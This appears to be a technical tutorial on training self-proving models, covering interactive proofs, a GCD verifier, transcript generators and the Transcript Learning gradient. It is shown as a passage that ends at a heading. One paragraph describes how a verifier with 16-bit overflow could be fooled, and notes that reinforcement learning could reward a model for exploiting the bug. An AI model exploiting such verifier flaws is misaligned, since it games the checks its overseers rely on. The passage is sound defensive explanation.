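# Training self-proving models from accepted transcripts and verifier feedback

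## What a self-proving model is trained to do

A self-proving model is a machine-learning model that answers a question and then convinces a verifier that the answer is correct. The verifier is a fixed, hand-written program that may question the model about its answer before accepting or rejecting. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum, 2024) introduced such models and two methods of training them. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025 under the title *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*.

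Self-proving models address a limitation of accuracy, which is an average over many test questions. If a model is 99% accurate, one answer in a hundred is wrong, and the average does not reveal which. *Self-Proving Models*, a set of lecture slides (Paradise, 2026), describes a user who has one input and the model's one output for it, and wants to know whether to trust that output. Raising the average reduces this problem but does not remove it. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system with 99.9% accuracy still fails about 1,000 times in a million queries. Failures may also be unevenly distributed. On some families of school mathematics problems with varying numbers, Kim and colleagues found that three fairly small language models failed systematically rather than at random, so a user whose question is of a kind the model often gets wrong is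 much more likely to receive a wrong answer than the average suggests.

### Interactive proofs

The remedy comes from complexity theory. In 1985 Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, described a kind of proof in which the recipient, called the verifier, asks questions instead of reading a fixed text, and tolerates a very small chance of error. The prover answers the questions. The verifier has limited computing time and does not trust the prover, which may be far more powerful.

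Amit and colleagues apply this to the outputs of a model. Let F\* be the function that gives the correct output for every input. The verifier V receives an input x and a claimed output y, where the claim is that y = F\*(x). In each of R rounds, V sends a question and the prover P sends back a reply. After the last round V accepts or rejects. V may make random choices, and it must be efficient, meaning that its running time grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. Two conditions make this an interactive proof:

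- *Completeness.* There is an honest prover P\* such that, for every x, if y = F\*(x), then V accepts with probability 1 after interacting with P\*.
- *Soundness.* For every prover P and every x, if y ≠ F\*(x), then V accepts with probability at most s. The number s is the soundness error.

Goldreich (2025), in *Probabilistic Proof Systems*, gives an example in which the prover claims that two systems of equations are different, meaning that no renaming of variables and reordering of equations turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one of the two at random, scrambles its variable names and the order of its equations, and asks the prover which system it started from. If the systems differ, a powerful enough prover can always answer correctly. If they are the same up to renaming and reordering, the scrambled version could equally have come from either, so no prover can be right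 with probability above 1/2. One run therefore has s = 1/2, and k runs with fresh random choices reduce the error to 2⁻ᵏ, which is 1/1024 for ten runs.

The secrecy of the coin toss matters because a verifier without randomness sends predictable questions. Goldreich (2008), in an earlier primer on *Probabilistic Proof Systems*, notes that the prover could then write out all its replies in advance, making the exchange an ordinary written proof. Some useful verifiers work that way. In the experiments of Amit and colleagues on greatest common divisors, the verifier reads a pair of integers that serves as the proof, sends no questions, and has a soundness error of zero.

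Soundness covers every input and every prover. The probability in the condition comes from random choices during the interaction, never from a draw of typical inputs, so the guarantee is as good on a bizarre input as on a common one. It also holds whether the prover is a badly trained model or one that somebody has tuned to deceive. Even unlimited computing power does not help a dishonest prover, a point that *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), a paper on interactive proofs in AI safety, keeps separate from the weaker notion of an interactive argument, which protects only against provers that run in polynomial time. For training this has a pleasant consequence. However hard one optimises a model against the verifier, the result is still just another prover, and it gets any given wrong answer through with probability at most s. (A bug in the verifier's code voids all of this, since the program then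 no longer meets the definition.)

### Correctness and Verifiability

Completeness promises only that some honest prover exists. Whether a particular trained model can play that part is a separate matter, and one that has to be measured. Write P_θ for the model with parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts, and μ for the distribution from which inputs come. Two probabilities describe the model:

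correctness(θ) = Pr[ y = F\*(x) ]

ver(θ) = Pr[ V accepts (x, y) after interacting with P_θ ]

In both probabilities, x is a random input from μ and y is the model's answer to it. The second probability, called Verifiability, also accounts for the randomness of the questions and replies. Amit and colleagues call a model β-Self-Proving for a particular verifier V and input distribution μ if its Verifiability is at least β. Changing the task requires writing another verifier and, with their current methods, training another model.

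The verifier's guarantee therefore holds in the worst case, while the model's holds on average. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes self-proving models in the same terms, with soundness against every prover and success in convincing the verifier over an input distribution. The asymmetry is deliberate, because an honest prover has to handle every input, while a model needs to handle only those that tend to come up. *Self-proving LLM (contd.)* (Zhao and Kang, 2026), notes of a lecture by Paradise, gives this as the reason to train a model even when an honest prover is already available, since the model may take less compute to run.

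High Verifiability forces high correctness. Suppose ver(θ) ≥ β. Then

β ≤ Pr[ V accepts ] = Pr[ y correct and V accepts ] + Pr[ y wrong and V accepts ]

≤ Pr[ y correct ] + s,

and so correctness is at least β − s. The first term cannot exceed the probability of a correct answer, and soundness caps the second at s. With β = 0.96 and s = 0.01, the model must be right on at least 95% of inputs. The bound is a little loose, because a wrong answer has to occur before it can slip through. Replacing s by s · Pr[ y wrong ] in the last line gives a correctness of at least (β − s)/(1 − s), or about 95.96%.

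A model can usually give correct answers and still often fail to prove them. One model trained by Amit and colleagues gave the correct greatest common divisor 98.8% of the time, but the verifier accepted its proofs only 60.3% of the time.

Soundness with s = 0.01 means that a wrong answer is accepted with probability at most 1%. It does not mean that an accepted answer is right with probability 99%, because that probability also depends on how often the model is wrong. In the example, at most 4.04% of answers are wrong and at most 1% of those are accepted, so over the whole distribution no more than about 4 in 10,000 accepted answers are false. On a single input, the fraction can be much higher. If the model always answers that input incorrectly, every accepted answer to it is false, though acceptances will be rare.

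A user who worries about such inputs wants a smaller s, and a verifier with s = 0 removes the worry. Otherwise, she can repeat the interaction on the same answer and accept only if every run succeeds. An honest prover never fails, so repetition only takes it more time. But a trained model does fail, and Zhang and colleagues describe the general problem that each extra check guards against false claims but gives a true claim another chance to be rejected. A model that successfully defends a correct answer in 98% of runs passes all ten of ten independent runs only about 82% of the time.

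### What to do with a rejected answer

Rejection can mean that the answer is wrong or that the model botched the proof of a correct answer. The verifier's single bit does not distinguish these cases, so a user should treat a rejected answer as unproved and either ask the model for another attempt or try a different model or method.

Whether another attempt is worth making depends on the input. Let p(x) be the probability that the verifier accepts a single attempt on input x, where an attempt consists of an answer and its proof. If attempts are independent, the verifier accepts at least one of k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p(x))ᵏ. This is about 83% when p(x) = 0.3 and k = 5, but it is zero for every k when p(x) = 0.

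Verifiability is the average of p(x) over the distribution μ, and the average does not show this difference. Suppose two models each have a Verifiability of 60%. The first succeeds with probability 0.6 on every input, so five attempts raise its acceptance rate to about 99%. The second always succeeds on 60% of inputs and always fails on the rest, so retrying does not help. The systematic failures that Kim and colleagues observed suggest that real models can behave partly like the second, though their experiments tested plain answers, not proofs.

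Retrying also needs some randomness in the model's output, since a model that always picks its most probable continuation will repeat itself. Unless s = 0, retrying weakens the protection against wrong answers. If s = 0.01 and all ten attempts produce wrong answers, the verifier can accept at least one of them with probability up to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%. A user who plans to retry should therefore choose s based on the number of attempts.

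### Models, gradients and policies

The models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token (a symbol from a fixed finite vocabulary) at a time. In a forward pass, the model computes a probability for every possible next token given the text so far. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again, until it draws a special end token. To produce a proof, the model first writes its answer y after the input x. The verifier's first question is then added to the text, the model writes only its reply, and the same happens in each later round.

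The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If a three-token proof has next-token probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the model writes it with probability 0.36. Every token with probability below 1 lowers the product, so a long proof can be unlikely even when each of its tokens is likely.

Training changes the parameters θ. Suppose one wants the token 1 to become more likely after the text 0100. The probability of that token depends smoothly on θ, so one can compute how fast it (or its logarithm) would rise if each parameter increased slightly. That list of rates, one per parameter, is the gradient, and computing it is the backward pass. A gradient step moves all the parameters a short way in the direction of the gradient:

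θ ← θ + λ · gradient

The learning rate λ sets the length of the step. Ordinary training repeats this step many times over many examples.

In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to the actions available in each situation. Here the situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token. Each attempt receives a reward of 1 if the verifier accepts and 0 if it rejects. The aim is to find parameters that make the average reward, which equals the Verifiability, large.

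### Why the verifier's decision is hard to train on

Ideally, training would take gradient steps on ver(θ) directly. Amit and colleagues assume that the learner, the procedure that trains the model, can sample inputs from μ and has their correct outputs and the verifier's code. But the learner can't get a gradient by differentiating that code, because the verifier V is an arbitrary efficient program that reads discrete tokens and returns a single bit. For example, a program that checks whether one number divides another switches between "reject" and "accept" with no values in between.

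The *probability* of acceptance, however, does vary smoothly with θ. For a fixed input and a verifier V that asks no questions, it is the sum, over every pair of answer and proof the model might write, of the probability of writing that pair times 1 if V accepts or 0 if V rejects. Only the probabilities of writing each pair depend on θ, so the sum has a gradient. But there are too many terms to compute one by one, since a vocabulary of 210 tokens allows more than 10²³ texts of ten tokens. The learner has to estimate the gradient from a manageable number of sampled transcripts. A transcript is the record of one interaction, including the answer, the questions and the replies.

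The closest precedent, and the one Amit and colleagues name as their inspiration, is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's judgements of their outputs. A verifier is much easier to consult than a person because the learner can run it any number of times. But the verifier returns only one bit, after the last round, and that bit does not indicate which reply went wrong. A model that never produces an acceptable proof gets zero every time, so it cannot learn from this feedback.

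Two methods train a self-proving model. Transcript Learning trains the model to reproduce, token by token, transcripts from another source that the verifier has already accepted, which raises a lower bound on Verifiability. Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback has the model generate its own attempts and takes gradient steps towards those the verifier accepts. This estimates the gradient of Verifiability itself, but it requires a model that already succeeds some of the time.

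## Writing the verifier and collecting accepted transcripts

Training a self-proving model starts with writing the verifier, because its rules determine what counts as a proof. Transcript Learning also needs accepted transcripts before the first gradient step.

### Requirements on the verifier

The designer of a verifier V has to prove from V's specification that its soundness error is small. V must also use less computation than the honest prover. Otherwise, as Amit and colleagues note, V could do the honest prover's computation itself and wouldn't need a proof. The learner must also be able to run V quickly, since reinforcement learning calls V on every attempt.

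The designer also decides which answers count as correct, and for some tasks an approximate answer is good enough. In one example from Amit and colleagues, the task is to count the primes up to x, where x is below a billion. Suppose a user can tolerate an error of up to 1,000. V must then always accept the exact count from an honest prover, and it may accept a count that is off by more than 1,000 with probability at most s. It may accept or reject an inexact count that is off by 1,000 or less. The earlier bound still holds, so a model with Verifiability β gives a tolerable answer with probability at least β − s.

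### A verifier for greatest common divisors

The greatest common divisor (GCD) of two positive integers is the largest integer that divides both. The input is a pair (x₀, x₁), and the claim is that y = GCD(x₀, x₁). V could run the Euclidean algorithm, which finds the GCD by repeated division with remainder, but that would repeat the prover's work. Instead, V asks for two integers z₀ and z₁, either of which may be negative, and accepts if three checks succeed:

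1. z₀x₀ + z₁x₁ = y
2. y divides x₀
3. y divides x₁

When y is the GCD, integers that satisfy the equation are Bézout coefficients. Bézout's identity guarantees that every pair of positive integers has them, and the extended Euclidean algorithm finds them. An honest prover can therefore always convince V of a correct answer, which gives completeness.

For soundness, let g be the true GCD and suppose that a positive y passes all three checks. By checks 2 and 3, y is a common divisor of x₀ and x₁, so y ≤ g. Since g divides both x₀ and x₁, it also divides z₀x₀ + z₁x₁, which equals y by check 1, so g ≤ y. Hence y = g. V is deterministic and accepts no wrong answer, whatever integers the prover sends, so the soundness error is zero.

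Amit and colleagues illustrate this with 212 and 159, whose GCD is 53. The coefficients (1, −1) prove it because 212 − 159 = 53, 212 = 4 · 53 and 159 = 3 · 53. A claim that the GCD is 51 fails all three checks. Dividing 212 and 159 by 51 leaves remainders of 8 and 6, so checks 2 and 3 fail. Check 1 fails for any integer coefficients z₀ and z₁, because 212z₀ + 159z₁ is always a multiple of 53 and 51 is not.

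V must check both the equation and divisibility. A claim of 1 passes the divisibility checks, since 1 divides everything, but no coefficients produce it. A claim of 106 satisfies the equation, since 2 · 212 − 2 · 159 = 106, but 106 does not divide 159. V must also reject any y that is not positive. Otherwise it would accept −53, which divides both inputs and satisfies the equation with coefficients (−1, 1).

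V's checks take two multiplications, one addition and two remainders. They save nothing for 212 and 159, because the Euclidean algorithm finishes in two divisions. The algorithm needs 18 divisions for 6765 and 4181, while V still does the same five operations.

The soundness proof assumes exact integers, so the program has to use exact integer arithmetic. If it stores every number in 16 bits, it silently drops multiples of 65,536. A dishonest prover could then claim that GCD(212, 159) = 1 and send the coefficients (0, 7007). The true sum is 7007 · 159 = 1,114,113, but the program computes 1, because 1,114,112 is 17 · 65,536. All three checks pass, even though the true GCD is 53. Reinforcement learning against this program could reward the model for finding such coefficients.

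### Writing the proof as tokens

The model writes tokens, so the numbers need a written form. In the main experiments of Amit and colleagues, each integer consists of a sign, its digits in base 210, and a delimiter, a token that marks which number has just ended. Each of the 210 possible digits is a single token. The number 212 is 1 · 210 + 2, so its digits are 1 and 2, while 159 is a single digit. The whole example becomes

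+, 1, 2, x₀, +, 159, x₁, +, 53, y, +, 1, z₀, −, 1, z₁

where x₀, x₁, y, z₀ and z₁ now stand for the five delimiters. The first seven of the 16 tokens are the input, and the model has to write the other nine. Any integer up to 10,000, the largest input in the experiments, needs at most two digits. Base 210 is 2 · 3 · 5 · 7, and earlier work on GCDs had found that models learn faster in a base with many prime factors. The last digit in base 210 shows whether a number is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, much as the last decimal digit does for 2 and 5.

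The model writes the answer y before the coefficients, so it tries to prove an answer it has already given. The learner pads the end of sequences with null tokens as needed to make them all the same length. It ignores the null and input tokens when updating the parameters, because the model never has to produce them in use.

V has to turn the tokens back into integers before it can check anything. Soundness must hold for every string the prover might send, so V should reject a reply with a missing delimiter or a misplaced sign instead of trying to repair it.

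### Transcript generators

Amit and colleagues use the term transcript generator for a source of transcripts. Given x, it returns

π = (y, q₁, a₁, …, q_R, a_R),

an answer followed by the questions and replies of R rounds. The questions must have the same distribution as those V would send. A transcript generator is honest if V accepts every transcript it can return. The definition does not require the learner to have a prover, so the transcripts may come from a program, a person or an old file.

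The condition on the questions prevents a mistake that is easy to make. Recall the verifier that secretly picks one of two systems of equations, scrambles it and asks which one it started from. A prover that always replies "the first" is right half the time. If we keep only its accepted transcripts, V picked the first system in all of them. A model that imitates these transcripts perfectly will also always reply "the first", and V will reject half of its proofs. Keeping only accepted transcripts does not cause this problem when V asks no questions, as in the GCD case, or when the prover always succeeds.

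### Running an efficient honest prover

The most direct way to collect transcripts is to draw inputs x from μ, run the honest prover against V on each, and record the interaction. For GCDs, this means running the extended Euclidean algorithm and recording its output. The inputs then have the right distribution, as long as μ still describes what users ask once the model is in use.

Collecting accepted transcripts requires an honest prover that runs in reasonable time, and classical interactive proofs often lack one. The theorem IP = PSPACE gives an interactive proof for every problem solvable in polynomial memory, but its honest prover takes exponential time, which is too slow for collecting millions of transcripts.

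Doubly-efficient interactive proofs fill this gap. *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP=PSPACE* (2026) defines them as proofs in which, if computing the answer takes time T, the prover runs in time at most polynomial in T and the verifier in significantly less than T. The limit on the prover's time applies only to the honest prover, and soundness is as strong as before.

*Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017), the full version of a 2008 paper, began this line of work. It describes a computation as a circuit of logic gates. The circuit's size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output, which is roughly the time the computation would take with unlimited parallel processors. For circuits regular enough to have a short description, the prover runs in time polynomial in the size. The verifier's time is the input length multiplied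 by a polynomial in the depth and the logarithm of the size. The verifier therefore saves a lot of time on computations that parallelise well, such as many matrix computations, but none when the depth is close to the size. A single run has a soundness error of 1/2, which repetition reduces.

Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum (2016), in *Constant-Round Interactive Proofs for Delegating Computation*, removed the dependence on depth for a different class of problems. Their proofs cover anything computable in polynomial time using memory of at most a small fixed power of the input length. The verifier runs in almost linear time, and the number of rounds is constant, which would suit a language model because every round adds text for it to process. *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* (2025) develops one of their building blocks, which proves many statements together with much less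 work than separate proofs would take. In an unambiguous proof, the prover has only one successful strategy, but a GCD statement can have many valid proofs. For example, both (4, −5) and (1, −1) prove that GCD(212, 159) = 53, and the generator's choice among valid proofs affects how well imitation works.

The provers in these theorems can be too slow in practice even when they run in polynomial time. Czerner, Esparza and Winslow (2026) built *iSMC*, a working system for model checking, which means deciding whether a model of a system, such as a circuit or a protocol, has a stated property. iSMC first solves the problem in the ordinary way and keeps a trace of the operations on logical formulas that led to the answer. V receives the trace, and the protocol turns the formulas into polynomials rather than having V re-execute the trace. For example, "a or b" becomes a + b − ab, which has the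 right value when a and b are 0 or 1 but can also be evaluated at any other numbers.

V queries the prover for the values of these polynomials at random points, computed modulo the prime 2⁶¹ − 1. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so a false claim about an operation's result almost certainly leads to a false claim about the operation's inputs. V follows the claims back through the trace until they concern single variables, which it can check without the prover.

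In experiments that gave the prover up to 15 minutes, V never took more than 3.6 seconds, and its chance of missing a wrong result was at most 2.54 · 10⁻⁷. Proving took between 1 and 2.8 times as long as solving. The tradeoff was that the solver ran on average 5.84 times slower than NuSMV, an established model checker. A remaining weakness is that the trace V has to read can, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

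iSMC's prover is conventional code, and a trained model might find it hard to imitate. It would have to do exact arithmetic with 61-bit numbers in reply to questions that nobody can predict, whereas a GCD proof is two short integers. An efficient honest prover makes transcripts cheap to collect, but that does not make them easy to learn.

All of these protocols also assume a computation that someone can write down completely. *How to Avoid Debate* extends doubly-efficient proofs to computations that consult an outside source, such as a database or human judgement. One of its constructions requires that the result stay the same when a small fraction of the source's answers are wrong, so that V can spot-check the answers. If a single wrong answer could change the result, V would have to check every answer and would no longer be efficient.

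### Generating backwards

Sometimes nobody knows an efficient way to find a proof for a given problem, but it is easy to start with a proof and construct a matching problem. For example, integrating a function can be difficult, but anyone can pick a function and differentiate it to get an integration problem with a known solution. Amit and colleagues propose collecting transcripts this way and give an example from cryptography.

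To set up a Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret over a public channel, one wants a large prime p together with the prime factors of p − 1. Starting from p, this requires factoring p − 1, for which no efficient general method is known. The backward method chooses the factors first, multiplies them, adds 1 and tests whether the result is prime. With the factors 2, 3 and 7:

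- 2² · 3 · 7 + 1 = 85, which is 5 · 17.
- 2³ · 3 · 7 + 1 = 169, which is 13².
- 2⁴ · 3 · 7 + 1 = 337, which is prime.

The training example has the input x = 337 and the proof (2⁴, 3, 7). V checks that 337, 2, 3 and 7 are prime and that 2⁴ · 3 · 7 = 336. Both checks stay fast for large numbers, because testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. Amit and colleagues expect a prime after a few attempts. About 700 attempts is a better estimate for a 2,048-bit p, since roughly one in 710 odd numbers of that size is prime, but 700 primality tests still take little compute.

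Once training is over, though, the model has to work forwards. Goldwasser and colleagues point out in *Delegating Computation* that a prover who generates the input can keep a secret about it, such as its factorisation, while a prover who receives the input from outside has no such help. The backward generator has this advantage, but the trained model does not. If a user sends the model a large prime p, it has to find the factors of p − 1 on its own. A model that reliably did this for primes of cryptographic size would be a new and very fast factoring method, so high Verifiability there is unrealistic. Backward generation is more promising where users' inputs follow a pattern the model can learn.

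### Reusing stored transcripts

The third source is a file of accepted transcripts whose prover is no longer available, perhaps because it was a service that has shut down or a human expert. Transcript Learning never calls the prover, and Zhao and Kang note that the learner can discard it once the transcripts exist.

The learner should still rerun V on every stored transcript, which takes little compute and catches corrupted records and proofs that passed an older, faulty version of V. If V's decision depends on secret coin tosses, as with the scrambled equations, the file must include those tosses too. When V asks questions, the learner should also compare the stored questions with fresh ones from V, since the accepted transcripts of a fallible prover contain mainly questions it could answer. The file also contains only inputs that the old prover was given and managed to prove, so difficult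 inputs may be rare or missing.

### When the inputs have the wrong distribution

Backward generation can distort the inputs more severely, because the choice of solutions determines which problems appear. Amit and colleagues warn that a model may learn patterns of the construction process instead of a skill that generalises. For certified primes, a generator that builds p − 1 only from factors below 100 never produces a prime p for which p − 1 has a large prime factor, although most large primes have this property. The model could do well on such data by trying small divisors.

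Suppose users ask for the GCDs of pairs drawn uniformly from 1 to 10,000. About 61% of these pairs have a GCD of 1, and in general a GCD of g has a probability of about 0.61/g². Now suppose a backward generator picks g uniformly from 1 to 100 and multiplies it by each of two random coprime numbers, chosen so that the products stay below 10,000. Only 1% of its pairs have a GCD of 1. A model that fails on every pair with a GCD of 1 and succeeds on all others has a Verifiability of 99% on the generated inputs and about 39% on the inputs that users send.

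How far apart the two figures can be depends on how far apart the distributions are. Let μ be the distribution in use, ν the generator's distribution, and D the largest difference between the probabilities that μ and ν give to any set of inputs. Then

ver_μ(θ) ≥ ver_ν(θ) − D.

In the GCD example D is about 0.86, so even a Verifiability of 96% on generated inputs guarantees only about 10% in use.

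The learner can detect this skew because it can sample inputs from μ even without transcripts for them. Before training, one can compare simple properties of the generated and real inputs, such as their size or, here, their GCD. One can also train a small classifier to tell them apart. If it does much better than chance, the distributions differ, although a failed classifier does not prove that they match. The decisive test is to measure Verifiability after training, both on fresh inputs from μ and on generated inputs that the model has not seen. A large gap between the two figures reveals the problem, and measuring it requires only V's decisions, not correct answers.

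If both distributions are known, the learner can correct the skew by discarding examples. In the GCD case, keeping each generated pair with probability 1/g², where g is its GCD, restores roughly the right proportions but discards about 98% of the data. It still leaves out pairs with a GCD above 100, because the generator never makes any. Sometimes a better generator avoids the skew. For certified primes, Amit and colleagues cite a 2003 method by Adam Kalai that draws a uniformly random number together with its prime factors, without factoring anything. If the generator uses this method to choose p − 1 and keeps only the cases where p is prime, every prime in the range is equally likely. Where no such method exists, Amit and colleagues recommend using diverse generators and testing on inputs from outside the training distribution.

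### Why train a model when an honest prover exists?

In the March 2026 lecture that Zhao and Kang recorded, Paradise argued that a model can be useful even when an efficient honest prover exists, because a model that handles only typical inputs may take less compute to run than the prover. Collecting the transcripts and training the model take extra compute, but only once.

Whether this works out is a matter of arithmetic. Let h be the cost of running the honest prover on an input, m the cost of running the model, and v the cost of verification. Suppose a user tries the model first and falls back on the honest prover whenever V rejects. With a Verifiability of β, the average cost is m + v + (1 − β)h. This is less than h when

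m + v < βh.

Running a model with a Verifiability of 60% and verifying its outputs must therefore cost less than 60% of what running the honest prover costs. The savings over all later inputs must also exceed the initial expense.

The GCD model, which has 6.3 million parameters, takes roughly 100 million arithmetic operations to write the nine tokens of the example, while the Euclidean algorithm needs at most about 20 divisions for numbers of this size. The model is a test of the training methods and does not support Paradise's reply, which the lecture notes present as an intuition, without measurements. The reply is more plausible where the honest prover is slow. Zhao and Kang say that in practice people very rarely generate transcripts with an honest prover, because of the expense, and tend to do a little Transcript Learning followed by reinforcement learning.

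The objection also assumes that someone can run an honest prover on the user's input. With backward generation, the factors of p − 1 are known only for primes the generator built, and with stored transcripts, the prover is no longer available. In those cases, a user without the model would have to accept an unproved answer or search slowly for a proof.

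## Transcript Learning step by step

A learner with a source of accepted transcripts can train the model to reproduce them. A transcript contains every reply that led V to accept, so the learner gets a training signal at each token instead of one bit at the end. Using terms from research on mathematical reasoning, Amit and colleagues say that Transcript Learning supervises the process, while Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback supervises only the outcome.

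### Algorithm 1

The learner chooses a learning rate λ and a number of iterations N. Transcript Learning, which is Algorithm 1 in the paper, then runs as follows:

1. Set all parameters θ to zero.
2. Draw an input x from μ and an accepted transcript π\* for x from the transcript generator.
3. Run the model over x and π\*. For each token s that the prover sent, record α_s, the probability the model gives to that token after all the text before it, and d_s, the gradient of log α_s. Skip the tokens that V sent.
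4. Update the parameters: θ ← θ + λ · (∏ α_s) · (Σ d_s), where the product and the sum run over the prover's tokens.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until N iterations are complete, then output the average of the parameters over all iterations.

The prover's tokens encode the answer y and the replies a₁ to a_R. For the inputs 212 and 159, they are the nine tokens that encode 53, 1 and −1. In step 3, the model reads the finished transcript without generating any tokens, and the learner looks up the probability the model gives to each recorded token. For example, the α for the token 53 is the probability the model gives to 53 after reading the two inputs and a plus sign.

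One forward pass yields all nine probabilities, because the model computes a prediction at every position of the text and each prediction uses only the tokens before it. One backward pass is also enough, because the sum of the gradients d_s is the gradient of Σ log α_s, so the learner doesn't need to store nine separate lists of 6.3 million numbers.

Starting at zero and averaging at the end both come from the theory of gradient ascent on concave functions. For a concave function, the value at the average of several points is at least the average of the values at those points. This isn't guaranteed for neural networks, because two networks can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, and the average of their parameters may compute a different function.

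A standard transformer, the kind of network Amit and colleagues used in their experiments, never learns to use its input if all its parameters start at zero. Every token gets the same probability, and every gradient is zero except perhaps that of a constant term in the output layer. Training a transformer with the algorithm therefore starts from small random parameters, which still give nearly uniform probabilities.

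### Why the learner skips the verifier's tokens

V's questions stay in the text, and the model reads them before it writes each reply. The learner leaves them out of only the product and the sum because, as Zhao and Kang explain, the model never has to write them. It ignores the input for the same reason.

Training on the questions would also waste effort, since V draws many of them at random. If V sends a random 61-bit number, as in the model-checking protocol of iSMC, the model can predict it with probability at most about 4 · 10⁻¹⁹. Including this probability in the product would shrink the update by the same factor. The probability of a question does not depend on θ in any case, because V, not the model, chooses the question.

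A stored transcript already contains all of V's questions, including those that come after a given reply. The model must not see q₂ while predicting a₁, or it would learn to rely on information that it lacks in a real interaction. Amit and colleagues have the learner present the questions one at a time, and note that a proof system is sound only as long as the prover does not know the questions in advance. A transformer achieves the same effect by using only earlier tokens for each prediction.

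Training libraries use a mask to exclude tokens from the loss. For example, the loss function in NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.loss.masked_ce* by default ignores positions whose target is −100, so the learner can set the targets for the input, V's questions and the padding to −100. The model's output at each position predicts the next token, and the mask has to account for this shift. A mask that is off by one drops the first token of every reply and trains on the first token of V's next question instead.

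### Where the update comes from

The update in step 4 estimates the gradient of a quantity called the agreement. Draw x from μ and an accepted transcript π\* from the generator. Then let the model answer x and reply to the same questions as in π\*, and call the result π. The agreement is the probability that the two transcripts are identical:

A(θ) = Pr[ π = π\* ]

Since the questions are the same by construction, the transcripts are identical exactly when the model's answer and replies match those in π\*.

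Now fix x and π\*, and let p(θ) be the probability that the model reproduces π\*. The model writes one token at a time, so p is a product of next-token probabilities:

p(θ) = ∏ α_s(θ)

Each α_s is conditioned on all earlier tokens matching the transcript. This is exact for the agreement, even though in use the model has to continue from its own mistakes, because once the model writes a different token, the attempt no longer counts as a match, whatever comes after.

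The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p. Rearranged, this gives the identity

∇p = p · ∇log p.

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so

∇p = (∏ α_s) · ∇(Σ log α_s) = (∏ α_s) · (Σ d_s).

This is the update in step 4, apart from the learning rate. A(θ) is the average of p(θ) over x and π\*. Neither μ nor the generator depends on θ, so the average of the gradients is the gradient of the average:

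E[ (∏ α_s) · (Σ d_s) ] = ∇A(θ)

This is the gradient lemma of Amit and colleagues. An update from a single transcript can point in a poor direction, but the errors cancel over many transcripts. The learner does not need to differentiate V or sample output from the model.

### Why agreement is a lower bound on Verifiability

Raising A(θ) is useful because A(θ) ≤ ver(θ). Suppose V makes the same random choices in two interactions, the one that produced π\* and one with the model. As long as the model's replies match those in π\*, V receives the same text in both interactions and sends the same questions. If every reply matches, V also reaches the same decision, which is to accept, because it accepted π\*. The probability that every reply matches therefore cannot exceed the probability that V accepts.

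The argument assumes that the stored questions have the same distribution as V's, and the bound can fail if they don't. For example, the model that always replies "the first" to the scrambled equations has an agreement of 1 with the filtered transcripts but a Verifiability of only 1/2.

Because V may accept proofs that differ from π\*, the bound can also underestimate Verifiability, which is harmless. Suppose a generator has two valid proofs for every input and picks them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. A model that writes only valid proofs has a Verifiability of 1, but its agreement is at most 0.6, which it reaches by always writing the more common proof. A model that copies the generator's proportions has an agreement of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. A generator that always picks the same proof for the same input avoids this ceiling.

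### A two-token example

An example with invented numbers illustrates the update. Suppose a proof has two tokens and the model chooses each from two options. The model's two parameters, u₁ and u₂, each set the probability of one recorded token through the formula α = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). The derivative of log α with respect to u is then 1 − α.

Let the current probabilities be α₁ = 0.5 and α₂ = 0.2. The weight, meaning the product in front of the sum, is 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.1. The gradients of the logarithms are d₁ = (0.5, 0) and d₂ = (0, 0.8), and their sum is (0.5, 0.8). With λ = 1, the update adds

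0.1 · (0.5, 0.8) = (0.05, 0.08)

to the parameters. The probabilities rise to about 0.512 and 0.213, and the probability of the whole proof rises from 0.1 to about 0.109.

Differentiating the product directly confirms the direction. The slope of α itself is α(1 − α), which is 0.25 for the first token and 0.16 for the second. The slope of the product is 0.25 · 0.2 = 0.05 along u₁ and 0.5 · 0.16 = 0.08 along u₂.

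The pseudocode of Zhao and Kang mistakenly defines d as the gradient of the probability rather than of its logarithm, and takes the product over all tokens, including V's. In the example, even without any tokens from V, that version adds 0.1 · (0.25, 0.16) = (0.025, 0.016), which favours the first token when the true gradient favours the second. Paradise's slides for the same lecture place the logarithm correctly.

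### Comparison with ordinary next-token training

Language models usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss. For one transcript, summed over the prover's tokens, it is

L = −Σ log α_s

and a gradient step on it is

θ ← θ + λ · (Σ d_s).

This is step 4 without the product. In the two-token example, it adds (0.5, 0.8) to the parameters, which raises the probability of the proof from 0.1 to about 0.22. For a single transcript, the updates with and without the product point in the same direction, and they would be equal if the one with the product used a learning rate ten times larger.

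With many transcripts, no learning rate makes the updates of Algorithm 1 and cross-entropy training equal, because Algorithm 1 gives each transcript its own weight. If the model reproduces one transcript with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.0005, Algorithm 1 multiplies the first transcript's sum of gradients by a factor a thousand times larger than the second's, while cross-entropy training multiplies both sums by 1. Algorithm 1 therefore mostly strengthens what the model can nearly do already.

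Existing code for the cross-entropy L can be used to obtain the update of Algorithm 1 by minimising −e⁻ᴸ, where e⁻ᴸ is the probability p of the whole transcript. This loss has to be calculated for each transcript before averaging over a batch. Multiplying L by the weight e⁻ᴸ and differentiating the product gives the wrong update, because the weight also depends on θ. When p is below 1/e, or about 0.37, a gradient descent step on that product makes the transcript less likely.

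### The vanishing weight

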